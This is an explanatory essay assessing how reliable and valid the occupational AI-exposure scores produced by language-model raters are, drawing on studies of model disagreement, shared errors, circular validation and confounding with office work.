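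Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three frontier models the same tasks and the 2023 rubric. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The highest mean exposure among the models was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement on labels was as low as 57 percent.

Yin and colleagues then used the scores in a difference-in-differences analysis, as economists do. This method compares how an outcome changed for a more exposed group with how it changed for a less exposed one over the same years. If employment grew by 1 percent in the more exposed group and 3 percent in the less exposed one, the estimate is −2 percentage points. With data on individuals, the size of the estimate varied 2.4-fold depending on which model had rated the jobs. With data on counties, the estimate ranged from negative and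 statistically significant to positive and not significant.

The 2.4-fold difference may be partly a matter of units. If a strict rater scores all occupations within a narrow range, each 0.1 of exposure represents a bigger difference between jobs, so the estimated effect per 0.1 is larger. Units cannot change the sign of an estimate, however. The sign can change only if the models disagree about which jobs, and so which counties, are more exposed. Purely random errors in a score usually pull an estimate toward zero, but Yin and colleagues show that the errors in these scores are not purely random (economists call them "non-classical"), so they can bias a result in either direction.

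Retellings often overstate the county result. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin writes that exposure predicted job losses under one model and gains under another. The paper's positive estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so changing the model changed the result from a detected loss to no detected effect. The retellings also count four models, because they include the original GPT-4, and give a range of 14 to 51 percent. Yin's article calls this range a share of occupations, while Northwestern University calls it a share of the average job's tasks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* cites the same range as mean exposure, which fits the 3.6-fold spread. An official who copied the figure from a news story could easily misstate what it measures.

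The models seem to have interpreted the question differently. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that Claude was confident that AI could manage and supervise people, so it rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, while Gemini rated the same jobs very low. Neither reading is absurd, because the rubric excludes tasks that need a lot of human interaction but leaves the rater to decide whether drafting a performance review counts as supervising someone or as writing.

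*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* found more consistent scores across models. It scored O\*NET tasks with its own rubric, using Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, and Gemini's occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with those from each of the other two models. This suggests that a clearer question can bring models' scores closer together. But the correlations were also high because they compared occupation averages, in which task-level errors cancel, and because correlations ignore differences in level. GLM-5.3's mean score was 33.1, against 29.0 for Gemini.

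In *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) find that GPT's ratings are generally indistinguishable from those of human evaluators, whatever the exact prompting strategy. They tested it on more than 1,000 human-annotated tasks, such as rating how "pro innovation" a speech is. A rater can judge that from the text of the speech, but judging whether AI would halve the time a work task takes requires facts about the job and the technology that a one-line task description does not contain. Good performance on speeches is therefore weak support for GPT's exposure ratings.

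### How many raters, and which kind

Reliability shows how much a second and third rater would help. When language models do the rating, scores vary because occupations differ, because models disagree about them, and because one model can answer differently when asked again. Write V for the variance from each source, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, and n for the number of models, or of runs per model:

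reliability = V(occupation) ÷ [V(occupation) + V(model) ÷ n(models) + V(run) ÷ (n(models) × n(runs))]

Suppose the three variances are 0.040, 0.012 and 0.004.

| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one run | 0.040 ÷ (0.040 + 0.012 + 0.004) | 0.71 |
| One model, five runs | 0.040 ÷ (0.040 + 0.012 + 0.0008) | 0.76 |
| Five models, one run each | 0.040 ÷ (0.040 + 0.0024 + 0.0008) | 0.93 |

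Running five models once each takes the same number of ratings as running one model five times, but it is a much better design because more runs shrink only the last term. Even with thousands of runs, a single model could not exceed 0.040 ÷ 0.052 = 0.77.

What V(model) should include depends on how the scores are used. For a ranking, it should include only differences between models that are specific to particular occupations, since a model that scores every occupation higher or lower by the same amount doesn't change their order. For a cut-off such as "above 0.5," it should also include these uniform differences. If they add 0.020 to V(model), reliability drops from 0.71 to 0.53 with one model and from 0.93 to 0.85 with five.

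In *Nine Raters, One Index*, since updated with newer models, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) paired each of 44 work activities from the British Skills and Employment Surveys with 25 occupational groups. Nine models from three companies rated the resulting 1,100 combinations. The researchers then weighted the ratings by workers' own answers about how important each activity is in their job. The ratings' reliability, meaning how well one set of ratings reproduces another's ordering, depended on what changed between the two.

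| What changed between ratings | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed only, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed only, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Small changes to the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |

The random seed is the number that determines a model's random choices, so the first two rows show what happens when a researcher asks the same model again. This check takes the least effort and makes the index look most reliable. The last row is more surprising, because Google's own versions disagreed with each other as much as models from different companies did. An index maker who tests one model from each company could miss the disagreement between versions.

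Across all nine models, a single rating had a reliability of 0.75 and the average of nine ratings had 0.96. With 75 parts of variance between the combinations and 25 between raters, the formula also gives 75 ÷ (75 + 25 ÷ 9) = 0.96 for the average.

The ranking of jobs varied much less between models than their scores did. Any two models ordered the jobs fairly similarly, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but one model put under 0.1 percent of British jobs above 0.5 and another put 38 percent there. Henseke and colleagues therefore use only a job's rank in their analyses. Ministers can't use these ratings to estimate how many British jobs are highly exposed, but they can reasonably use them to identify which jobs are near the top.

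This differs from Yin's study, in which the models' rankings barely correlate, as she told Northwestern University. The rubric may explain much of the difference. Yin and colleagues used the 2023 version, which forces the rater to choose one label. Henseke and colleagues asked for a probability for each label and described the occupational setting in the prompt. When they tried the original single-label rubric, the model's ratings agreed with its own probability-based ratings at only 0.57, lower than the agreement between any two of the nine models.

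Averaging scores across models does not remove errors that the models share. If all nine models overrate writing tasks, perhaps because they learned from the same public discussion of which jobs AI threatens, the formula counts the error as part of V(occupation), which raises the calculated reliability. Henseke and colleagues say that their panel cannot detect such a shared error, however large.

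They recommend running every analysis once per rater and publishing the whole range. The rater accounted for about 5 percent of the uncertainty in their estimate of how pay had changed, but 98 percent in an estimate of job adverts that allowed for remote work. Researchers cannot know beforehand how much the rater will matter. This problem also affects government statistics. According to Henseke and colleagues, Skills England, which produces the UK Standard Skills Classification, had to revise its scoring procedures after repeated runs of the same prompts gave significantly different scores.

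### What the rubric decides

Even when raters agree perfectly, their scores can depend heavily on one line of the rubric. Henseke and colleagues count a task as exposed if AI saves a quarter of the time, whereas Eloundou and colleagues required half, and no experiment could show which threshold is right. When Henseke and colleagues raised their threshold to half and changed nothing else, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across workers.

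In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues varied two larger choices, the context given to the models and the way their ratings were combined. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET, once without context and once with it. The context was the news and research passages, the workplace facts and the rule that the most time-consuming part of a task decides its label. Mouchel and colleagues then combined the seven ratings either as a plain average or with weights fitted to records of Claude use. The two choices together give four versions of the index, all with the same models and label definitions.

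| Version | Mean task score | US workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No context, plain average | 0.465 | 69.0 million |
| No context, fitted to Claude use | 0.377 | 49.9 million |
| Context, plain average | 0.311 | 39.0 million |
| Context, fitted to Claude use | 0.257 | 30.1 million |

The number of workers counted as exposed falls by more than half between the first row and the last. Adding the context mainly lowered the scores overall and did not make the models better at ranking tasks. The three parts of the context were always included or left out together, so the design cannot show which of them lowered the scores.

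Fitting the weights gave one model, Qwen3, 51 percent of the total and gave two models none. With such uneven weights, combining the seven models reduces error only about as much as combining three equally weighted ones would. Two of the other models are built on earlier Qwen models, and together the three hold about three-quarters of the weight, so their errors may not be independent. Most AI tasks in the Claude records show no use, and the fitting procedure gave Qwen3 the most weight because it was the strictest rater. Mouchel and colleagues also publish the unfitted version and recommend it for describing what AI can do instead of how people use Claude.

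The credit given to tasks that need extra software, the choice that most affects the 2023 scores, also affects how the context-and-fitted version compares with them. With no credit, that version counts 8.6 million exposed workers, against 5.5 million under the 2023 labels. It counts about 6 million fewer than the 2023 labels with half credit and 29 million fewer with full credit. Whether exposure looks higher or lower than in 2023 therefore depends on the weight chosen. The weight also affects the ranking of occupations, which is almost identical in the two indices at half credit (rank correlation 0.92) but differs much more with no credit (0.54).

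This happens because the two sets of raters treat unbuilt software differently. GPT-4 put 41.4 percent of tasks in the classes that depend on added software or vision, while the newer models, given context, put 12 to 24 percent there. Six of the seven newer models rated tasks as directly exposed more often than GPT-4 did. The rubric, models and prompt all changed between the two sets of ratings, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the gap.

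### Evidence, reasons and repeated runs

A model that rates a task from its description alone relies on what it absorbed in training. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue that no such rating should inform policy. They collected about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts, retrieved the passages most relevant to each task, and gave them to three open-weight models along with workplace facts. Raising the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers) from 0 to 1 changed the label of more than 20 percent of tasks when the models had no evidence, and of fewer than 1.6 percent when they had it.

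Henseke and colleagues found much less noise without any retrieved passages, probably in part because of the form of the answer. A model that gives E1 a 52% probability and E0 a 48% probability will switch between the labels from run to run if it has to choose one, but its rating will hardly change if it reports both probabilities. The two studies also tested different amounts of randomness, since Henseke and colleagues used temperatures no higher than 0.2.

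Stable labels can still be wrong, because every run gets the same passages and will repeat any exaggeration in them. Companies often announce products in terms that flatter them. As evidence of quality, Mouchel and colleagues reported that human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72 percent of the cases where the two methods disagreed. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, however, they decline to use similar comparisons as evidence because they had hand-picked the items. The best-supported benefit of retrieval is that a reader can open the passages behind a label and dispute them.

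Written reasons offer another way to examine ratings. Henseke and colleagues required each model to justify its probabilities and coded the justifications. Those that mentioned something AI could do went with higher scores, and those that mentioned a human constraint or an explicit limitation went with lower ones, even among ratings of the same activity in the same occupation. Coding the justifications with a second model gave similar results.

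That is useful evidence about response processes, the second of the testing profession's five sources of validity evidence, because the scores follow the considerations in the rubric. However, a model can give a reason that fits its answer without having used it to reach that answer, and consistent reasoning can start from a false picture of the job. A harder test would add a constraint to the task description, such as requiring a licensed person in the room, and check that the score falls.

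### Who is competent to rate

Eloundou and colleagues chose raters who knew language models well, but they acknowledge that good labels require people who do the job or know its tasks in depth. Their raters mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to when they labeled it. A rater who reads "prepare reports" without that context may think only of the typing and miss the home visit that a social worker has to make first.

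Workers' ratings can also be unreliable. Someone who tried a free chatbot once in 2023 may badly underrate what current systems can do, and someone who fears for their job has a reason to say that AI could never do it. Nobody has shown that either group's ratings are closer to the time AI saves, because the tests so far compare raters with each other. Mouchel and colleagues call the lack of outside human checks on their labels a limitation. They propose having people with experience in the relevant occupations label a random sample of contested tasks, under a preregistered plan.

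Language models are also imperfect judges of what AI can do. The seven models in *Who Counts as Exposed?* have 14 to 32 billion parameters and had to judge the abilities of much larger systems, which may have made their ratings conservative.

Competence also depends on what the score is for. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, object that the usual evaluations leave out liability, compliance and physical safety, and they build a model with separate factors for technology and risk. An accountant knows who has to sign the audit and who is liable if it is wrong. But the 2023 rubric counts a task as exposed if a tool halves the time at equal quality, whoever signs. An accountant who lowers the score because of liability is therefore a worse rater of exposure, though a better one for predicting adoption. Splitting the judgment would help. A worker could list the steps of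 a task and how long each takes, an AI specialist could judge each step, and the two could then time a sample of tasks as a test. This costs far more than prompting a model 19,000 times, but a few hundred timed tasks would be enough to estimate how large cheaper raters' errors are.

### Why scores age

Eloundou and colleagues warned in 2023 that their scores could rise or fall, since new capabilities might expose tasks that looked safe, and tasks that looked exposed might run into unforeseen difficulties. O\*NET's descriptions of work also change. Eloundou and colleagues rated 19,265 tasks from version 27.2, and version 30.2 has 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. Employment studies from 2026 still use the 2023 scores, partly, according to Mouchel and colleagues, because the original procedure was not designed to be rerun. Lund and colleagues see a widening gap between what such static scores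 capture and the evidence needed to answer policy questions.

Updating the scores by giving the old rubric to a newer model changes the rater as well as the AI under assessment. The newer model has different training, a different level of strictness and more recent information about what people use AI for. Yin and colleagues warn that researchers cannot update the scores this way "without introducing systematic bias relative to the original scores."

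Differences in score levels between model generations reflect the raters more than progress in AI. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 rated jobs as more exposed than GPT-4 had, and the Financial Times reports that Yin attributes some of this to what the newer models know about their own abilities. The British panel is evidence against relying on this explanation. If better AI drove the ratings, each generation should rate the same tasks higher than the last. But the mean rating from Google's models fell from 0.40 to 0.38 to 0.29, and the mean from OpenAI's rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35, even though AI improved greatly over those years.

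Having the new model also rate the AI of 2023 would separate the two changes, but only if the model can set aside what it knows about recent systems. Repeating the same timed tasks every year would not depend on this.

Mouchel and colleagues keep their index current by updating it on a schedule, publishing dated versions and keeping the earlier ones for comparison. To save computing, the procedure rates a task again only when the five most relevant passages about it change. Labels for physical work may therefore stay the same simply because news coverage of it is thin. Each update also refits the weights on the models, so an occupation's score can change between versions even if none of its tasks received a new rating.

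## Telling independent agreement from circular agreement

Researchers who publish a new exposure index usually defend it by showing that it correlates with an older one. Such a correlation is convergent evidence only if the two indices could have disagreed. If they share an input, a method or an assumption, they may agree even when both are wrong, and then the agreement is circular.

Anthropic's measure of how much people use Claude for each task depends partly on the 2023 labels of Eloundou and colleagues, so agreement between the two is partly circular. Mouchel and colleagues explain that a task scores above zero only if Anthropic's records show at least 100 uses of Claude for it and its 2023 label is not E0. A task labeled E0 scores zero however often people use Claude for it.

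Mouchel and colleagues calculated how often a task with recorded Claude use had a higher 2023 score than a task without it. Guessing would give 50 percent. The figure was 77 percent across 3,391 tasks, but 54 percent among the 1,863 that had passed the E0 filter. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since the remaining tasks can score only 0.5 or 1. Anthropic could settle how much of the 77 percent reflects independent agreement by recalculating its measure without the filter. If people rarely use Claude for E0 tasks, the figure would hardly change.

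The index that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to Claude use has what they call a "deliberate circularity." A task with no recorded use may be one that AI cannot help with or one that nobody has tried yet. They therefore filtered the zeros, giving less weight to those for tasks that their own seven models had rated as exposed, so the index partly depends on the ratings it was meant to correct. In one check, they fitted the weights without a fifth of the occupations and then scored that fifth. The correlation with Anthropic's occupation figures stayed at 0.69. This rules out a lucky fit, but not the effect of the filter, which also shaped the figures for the held-out occupations. In another check, they tested the index against a classification of tasks as physical or non-physical from a study of Microsoft's Copilot, which used no Anthropic data. Their scores separated the two groups better than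 the 2023 labels did. But GPT-5 did the classifying, so both sides of the comparison still relied on a language model reading O\*NET tasks.

### How shared errors raise a correlation

Suppose the scores of a rubric-based index vary across occupations for three reasons. Differences in true exposure account for 40% of the variance. Another 30% comes from the rubric misjudging some kinds of work, perhaps by rating every task with human contact E0 (no exposure). The remaining 30% comes from errors specific to that index, such as a rater's quirks.

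Suppose two indices follow the same rubric, and each gets 0.4 of its variance from true exposure and 0.3 from the rubric's errors. They correlate at 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70. A third index, made in a completely different way, gets 0.4 of its variance from true exposure and 0.6 from errors of its own. It is as accurate as the other two, but it correlates with each of them at only 0.40.

Averaging rubric-based indices removes the peculiar errors and leaves the rubric's errors untouched. For n indices:

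apparent reliability = (0.4 + 0.3) ÷ (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 ÷ n)

share from true exposure = 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 ÷ n)

| Rubric-based indices averaged | Apparent reliability | Share from true exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.57 |

An analyst who averages three such indices would report a reliability of 0.875, though true exposure accounts for only half of the average's variance. Adding more of them cannot raise that share above 0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 0.57. Averaging just one rubric-based index with the unrelated one gives 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15), which is also 0.57. An index maker with money for one more measure should therefore spend it on one that uses a different method.

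*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives a formula for how many independent raters a group of n raters is equivalent to: n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the raters' errors. In the example, the rubric causes half of each index's errors, so ρ is 0.5. Three indices are then equivalent to 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that number above two.

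Real index makers do not know these variances. They see only the correlations, here 0.70 between the rubric-based indices and 0.40 between each of them and the outsider. A second explanation fits these correlations equally well. The rubric-based indices might share no errors and get 0.70 of their variance from true exposure, while the outsider is a poor measure that gets only 0.23 of its variance from true exposure. The outsider would then correlate with them at √(0.70 × 0.23) = 0.40. A second outsider, made in yet another way and also correlating at 0.40 with the rubric-based indices, would separate the explanations. The two outsiders should correlate with each other at 0.40 if the rubric causes shared errors, and at 0.23 if the outsiders are poor measures.

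### What else two indices can share

When two indices share only a rubric, their agreement shows that different raters apply its rules in the same way, but not that the rules are right. To test the rules, a second team could write its own rubric from the same definition of exposure without seeing the original, or someone could time the tasks.

A shared task list is harder to avoid, because nearly everyone uses O\*NET. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compares the scores of Eloundou and colleagues with the AIOE and warns that the two are not wholly independent, since both rely on O\*NET. The first uses the database's tasks and the second its abilities, so their agreement is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on which part a researcher picks. But if O\*NET's description of an occupation is out of date, both scores will be wrong in the same direction. Rating the same occupations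 from job advertisements or workers' diaries would expose this error.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues measured this by asking models which of two responses was better, using questions with trusted answers. Ten judges, five small models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

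*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found little difference between leading models from different companies. Mixing large and small models helped more, because their errors correlated at only 0.07. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with human labels, as they would if they shared errors.

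Agreement between several models shows that a score is not one model's quirk, but the models may still share an error. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), cross-examining them will not reveal a shared error that is internally consistent, because there is no contradiction to find. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples instead. For exposure, the few hundred timed tasks would show both how large cheap raters' errors are and how often raters make the same ones.

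A newer model may also have been trained on the published scores. The 2023 labels are in a public repository, and newspapers have printed lists of the most exposed jobs for years. A model that rates translators as exposed could be repeating its training data, in which case its agreement with the 2023 scores would reflect only memorization. But a model trained on the scores might still judge the tasks afresh. An index maker could have several models rate real tasks mixed with invented ones of the same type. If the models agree less on the invented tasks, some of their agreement on the real ones probably comes from memorization.

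Researchers can also create agreement through choices they make after seeing the comparison. Adjusting a prompt to match human labels, as Eloundou and colleagues did, is a sensible way to get a model to follow instructions, but it makes agreement on those labels weaker evidence. Researchers can address this by setting some tasks aside until the prompt is final and by writing down, before making the comparison, which correlations would count as failure.

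### Exposure to AI or office work?

Two indices that share no inputs can still agree if both correlate with the same third factor. Office jobs differ from manual jobs in many ways, for example, so almost any two scores that separate them will correlate.

In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Sudhanshu Rai compared two sets of scores for 773 occupations, the AIOE and the GPT-4 scores of Eloundou and colleagues, with simple indices of how much cognitive and manual ability each job needs.

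| Correlation with | AIOE | Eloundou and colleagues | Webb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Manual ability | −0.91 | −0.83 | not given |
| AIOE | – | 0.86 | 0.03 |

A single pattern accounted for about 88 percent of the variation across occupations in exposure to the AIOE's AI applications, so an occupation exposed to image recognition was almost always exposed to translation too. This helps explain why the AIOE barely changed when Felten and colleagues dropped every application except language modeling.

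Rai's figures make it possible to work out how much of the 0.86 would remain among jobs with similar manual demands:

(0.86 − 0.91 × 0.83) ÷ √((1 − 0.91²) × (1 − 0.83²)) ≈ 0.45

Among jobs with similar cognitive demands, the same formula gives about 0.70. The two indices therefore still have something in common beyond the divide between office and manual work, but much less than 0.86 suggests. What remains could be exposure to AI or other errors they share.

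The difference matters for anyone who uses the scores to study pay. Both scores are associated with higher wages, but Rai found that the association reverses after controlling for cognitive ability. Wages in exposed jobs also seemed to diverge even before ChatGPT's release, but that pattern almost disappeared under the same control. Webb's associations with wages were more modest and did not reverse.

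Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, built an index with no information about AI in it. They took 232 O\*NET attributes, such as reading comprehension, use of e-mail and static strength, and extracted the single pattern that best summarizes how occupations differ. This index had a rank correlation of 0.87 with their combined score from five AI exposure indices and 0.91 with the AIOE. Ogut and Yin present this as validation, but it is at least as good a reason for worry, because an index can nearly reproduce the exposure ranking without any information about AI. The combined score's rank correlation with the share of workers who say they use AI at work was only 0.28. Ogut and Yin expected a moderate figure, because employers can be slow to adopt a tool that would help. A useful next step would be to check whether the AI-free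 index predicts reported use just as well.

None of this proves that the AIOE or the 2023 scores are wrong. Language models work with text, so a perfect exposure index would also be high for office jobs and low for roofers. Webb's index is independent of office work, but that doesn't show it is right either. It might measure something different, such as replacement by patented inventions, or it might be noisy. Rai says that nobody has tested its construct validity. The size of the disagreement is also uncertain. Rai found a correlation of 0.03 between Webb's index and the AIOE, but Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, gives 0.31.

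To tell whether an index measures AI exposure or just office work, researchers need cases where AI ability and office work differ. They could check whether an index ranks the tasks within office jobs in the same order as timed trials do. They could also follow tasks that AI has recently learned to do, such as reading charts from an image. The office content of those jobs has barely changed, so an index of exposure should rise while an index of office work would stay flat. Jobs that mix office and physical work would also be useful to study. Lund and colleagues report that Yin, Vu and Persico found some of the largest disagreements between models in these jobs.

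Two indices that seem to agree can also give different results after adjusting for office work. Across 754 occupations, Yu found that more exposed jobs are less dull, dirty and dangerous, whether exposure is measured by the AIOE or the 2023 scores. After adjusting for physical demands, training and wages, the association remained for the AIOE but was no longer distinguishable from zero for the 2023 scores.

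### Campbell and Fiske's table of traits and methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a design that checks for several of these problems at once. A researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulates all the correlations in what they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. They reasoned that agreement between similar methods shows reliability, while agreement between very different methods shows validity.

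Suppose a researcher wants to measure AI exposure and also the complexity of each job, because the two might be confused. A language model rates both from task descriptions, and trained observers rate both after watching people work. These correlations are invented:

| | Exposure, model | Complexity, model | Exposure, observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, model | 0.65 | | |
| Exposure, observers | 0.35 | 0.25 | |
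| Complexity, observers | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The model's exposure ratings and the observers' exposure ratings correlate at 0.35. On its own, that figure would look like modest but real convergent evidence. But the model's exposure ratings correlate at 0.65 with its own complexity ratings. If the ratings measured exposure and complexity well, the highest correlations in the table would be those between the model and the observers, 0.35 for exposure and 0.40 for complexity. Instead, who did the rating matters more than what they were rating, and the model may be giving much the same answer to both questions.

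Putka and colleagues propose to use this design on their 16 AI impact indices for the O\*NET program. Some indices would rate whether AI can automate a job's tasks, and others whether it can augment the people who do them. Some would rate individual tasks and others the whole occupation. Besides the tasks, a set of indices would cover "contextual performance," meaning behavior such as helping colleagues or mentoring new staff. When the indices are expressed for whole occupations, the researchers expect high correlations between those that target the same part of performance, lower correlations between those that target different parts but share an approach, and the lowest between those that share neither.

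The plan has two strengths. Putka and colleagues would write down the expected pattern beforehand, so that an awkward result is harder to explain away. They would also run several language models several times each, to separate differences between models from random variation between runs.

Language models would produce almost all the ratings, so the "methods" in the table would differ mainly in the question's wording and in whether it concerned a task or a whole occupation. Errors that language models share would raise every correlation in the table. O\*NET has no lists of contextual behavior, so a language model would also write the lists before a language model rated them. The indices of overall performance would almost certainly correlate highly with the narrower indices because they would use the same tasks and behaviors.

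Putka and colleagues describe automation and augmentation as distinct forms of AI impact, but in their table they classify them as part of the approach, along with the unit of analysis. A high correlation between an automation index and an augmentation index for the same tasks would then count as a success, though it could equally mean that the models can't distinguish replacing a worker from helping one. The program would do better to treat automation and augmentation as two traits and require their ratings to differ.

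Even with language models doing all the rating, the design could show that an index has failed. If ratings of task performance and contextual performance correlated at 0.95, they would not be separate measures. Success would be harder to establish, because a good pattern of correlations could come from well-worded prompts and the models' shared picture of each job. Putka and colleagues also mention comparing the indices with earlier ones and with independent expert ratings. The expert ratings would be the more useful comparison, because most of the earlier indices use the same O\*NET tasks and several use language models. Timed tasks would be better still, even if the program could afford them for only 50 occupations.

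### Three published claims of validation

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, score 236 occupations by how far AI agents could take over whole workflows. They report a rank correlation of 0.84 with the AIOE, which they call an independently validated measure. However, they build their capability scores with the AIOE's method, weighting each occupation's profile on O\*NET's 52 abilities by how well AI does on each ability, from 0.95 for written comprehension to 0 for static strength.

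The other parts of Gupta and Kumar's formula do little to distinguish occupations. The adoption rate is the same for every occupation in a given region and year, and the discount for work that needs a person applies to only 14 percent of tasks. Ogut and Yin's AI-free index had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the AIOE, so the new score's correlation of 0.84 is no evidence that it contains information about agents. The comparison is rough because Gupta and Kumar studied only six groups of occupations, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation.

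They also looked at occupations that the two indices rank differently, such as postal clerks, who come 16th on the AIOE and 159th on the new score. They take this gap as confirmation that the new score correctly discounts physical and interpersonal work. But if agreement between the rankings confirms one half of the formula and disagreement confirms the other, no result could have counted against the formula.

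Gupta and Kumar also ran two checks against employment figures instead of another index. Across occupations, the correlation between the score and the change in employment from 2023 to 2024 was −0.04. They then compared whole industries. In the second quarter of 2025, employment was down an average of 0.6 percent from a year earlier in finance, legal services and business support, which score high, and up 3.6 percent in health care, which scores low. They acknowledge that interest rates and post-pandemic hiring in health care also affect such figures, and comparing so few industries cannot separate those causes from AI.

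Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how much generative AI could help with each of 18,796 O\*NET tasks. Across 207 occupations, the scores correlated at 0.85 with γ, the upper-bound measure of Eloundou and colleagues, and at 0.21 with α, their lower-bound measure (the abstract gives 0.17). The correlation with the AIOE was 0.79. Espinal Maya treats the two high correlations as convergent evidence and the low one as discriminant evidence that help from AI and direct automation are different things.

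The 0.85 comes from two language models reading the same task list and answering similar questions. The 0.21 is even weaker support because α doesn't measure automation. It counts tasks that a chatbot alone would speed up, whether or not the worker keeps the job. Human raters and GPT-4 also agreed least about α, so the low correlation may only show that α is noisy. A fairer test could have used the same model's ratings of how far AI could replace the worker in each task. In a factor analysis of 11 measures, the replacement scores and the help scores both loaded on a main factor that explained 62 percent of the variance. They separated only on a second factor, which explained 15 percent.

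Espinal Maya found that the ratings of two Claude models correlated at 0.77 on 114 tasks, while those of GPT-4o-mini, from OpenAI, correlated with them at 0.41 and 0.31. Espinal Maya concludes that researchers who use one model's scores to correct for errors in another's should prefer two models from the same family. But that correction assumes that the two sets of errors are independent. Two models from one company are the least likely to meet that assumption, and their closer agreement may be a sign of shared error. The lower correlations could also mean that GPT-4o-mini is a poor rater, and adding models from other companies would help show whether it is.

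The paper also tests four ways of wording the prompt, and its abstract states that differences between tasks dominate differences between prompts. But its variance breakdown attributes 14 percent to tasks and 22 percent to prompts. One prompt asked how resistant a task is to AI, so its scale ran backwards. If Espinal Maya did not reverse it before the calculation, the breakdown means little and can't support the abstract's claim.

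Schaal had three models rate about 19,000 tasks on four theoretical criteria, such as whether plenty of training data exists and how much a task depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words. The index correlated at 0.72 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Schaal argues that this agreement between completely different prompts validates the use of language models as raters. The new prompt asked different questions but kept the structure of the 2023 exercise, with three levels of exposure, O\*NET tasks and double weight for core tasks, and language models again did the rating.

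The correlation of 0.72 shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular wording, but the difference between the questions is awkward for a validation. Schaal's index is supposed to measure whether a task can be automated in principle, while the 2023 scores measure what a language model could speed up at the time. If such different questions get similar answers, the models may be responding to a general impression of which jobs sound suited to AI. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Schaal's three models, shows how this can happen. It rated pharmacy, forest and library technicians as far more exposed than the other two models did, apparently because of the word "technician." If all three models had reacted to the word, they would have agreed on the same error.

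Schaal's index also disagrees with several older indices, including the AIOE, when the analysis holds the other indices constant. Schaal interprets this disagreement as a sign that automation has entered a new phase, but treats agreement with the 2023 scores as validation. Both interpretations are possible, but Schaal chose them after seeing the results. The paper suggests having people rate the tasks directly, which would be a better check.

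### What factor analysis can settle

Some researchers try to avoid choosing between indices by estimating what they have in common. Ogut and Yin assumed that one hidden factor lies behind six indices. Four come from language models that applied the 2023 rubric to O\*NET tasks: the original GPT-4, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. The other two are the AIOE and Webb's patent scores. An index's loading is its correlation with the factor. The four language-model indices and the AIOE had loadings between 0.90 and 0.96, and Webb's was 0.07. Ogut and Yin then excluded Webb's scores as a measure of something else, using a rule they applied before looking at any employment results.

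That rule keeps researchers from choosing the indices that give the answer they want. But which index looks like an outlier depends largely on which others are in the panel. Four of the six indices share a rubric and a task list. If the panel had contained four patent-based indices and one based on the rubric, the same rule might well have dropped the rubric-based index.

Ogut and Yin recognized that language models may share errors. They removed the common factor from the four language-model indices, which correlate with one another at more than 0.88, and found that the leftover correlations were all below 0.1. (The correlations above 0.88 suggest much closer agreement than Yin described to Northwestern University, perhaps partly because they compare whole occupations.) This check can detect an error that two of the models share, but an error common to all four becomes part of the factor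 and is removed with it. In the invented example above, several rubric-based indices would fit a one-factor model perfectly, with no leftover correlation, though 43 percent of the factor would be the rubric's mistakes. Similarly, when Ogut and Yin distorted every index in the same way in a simulation, their test for distortion came out close to zero.

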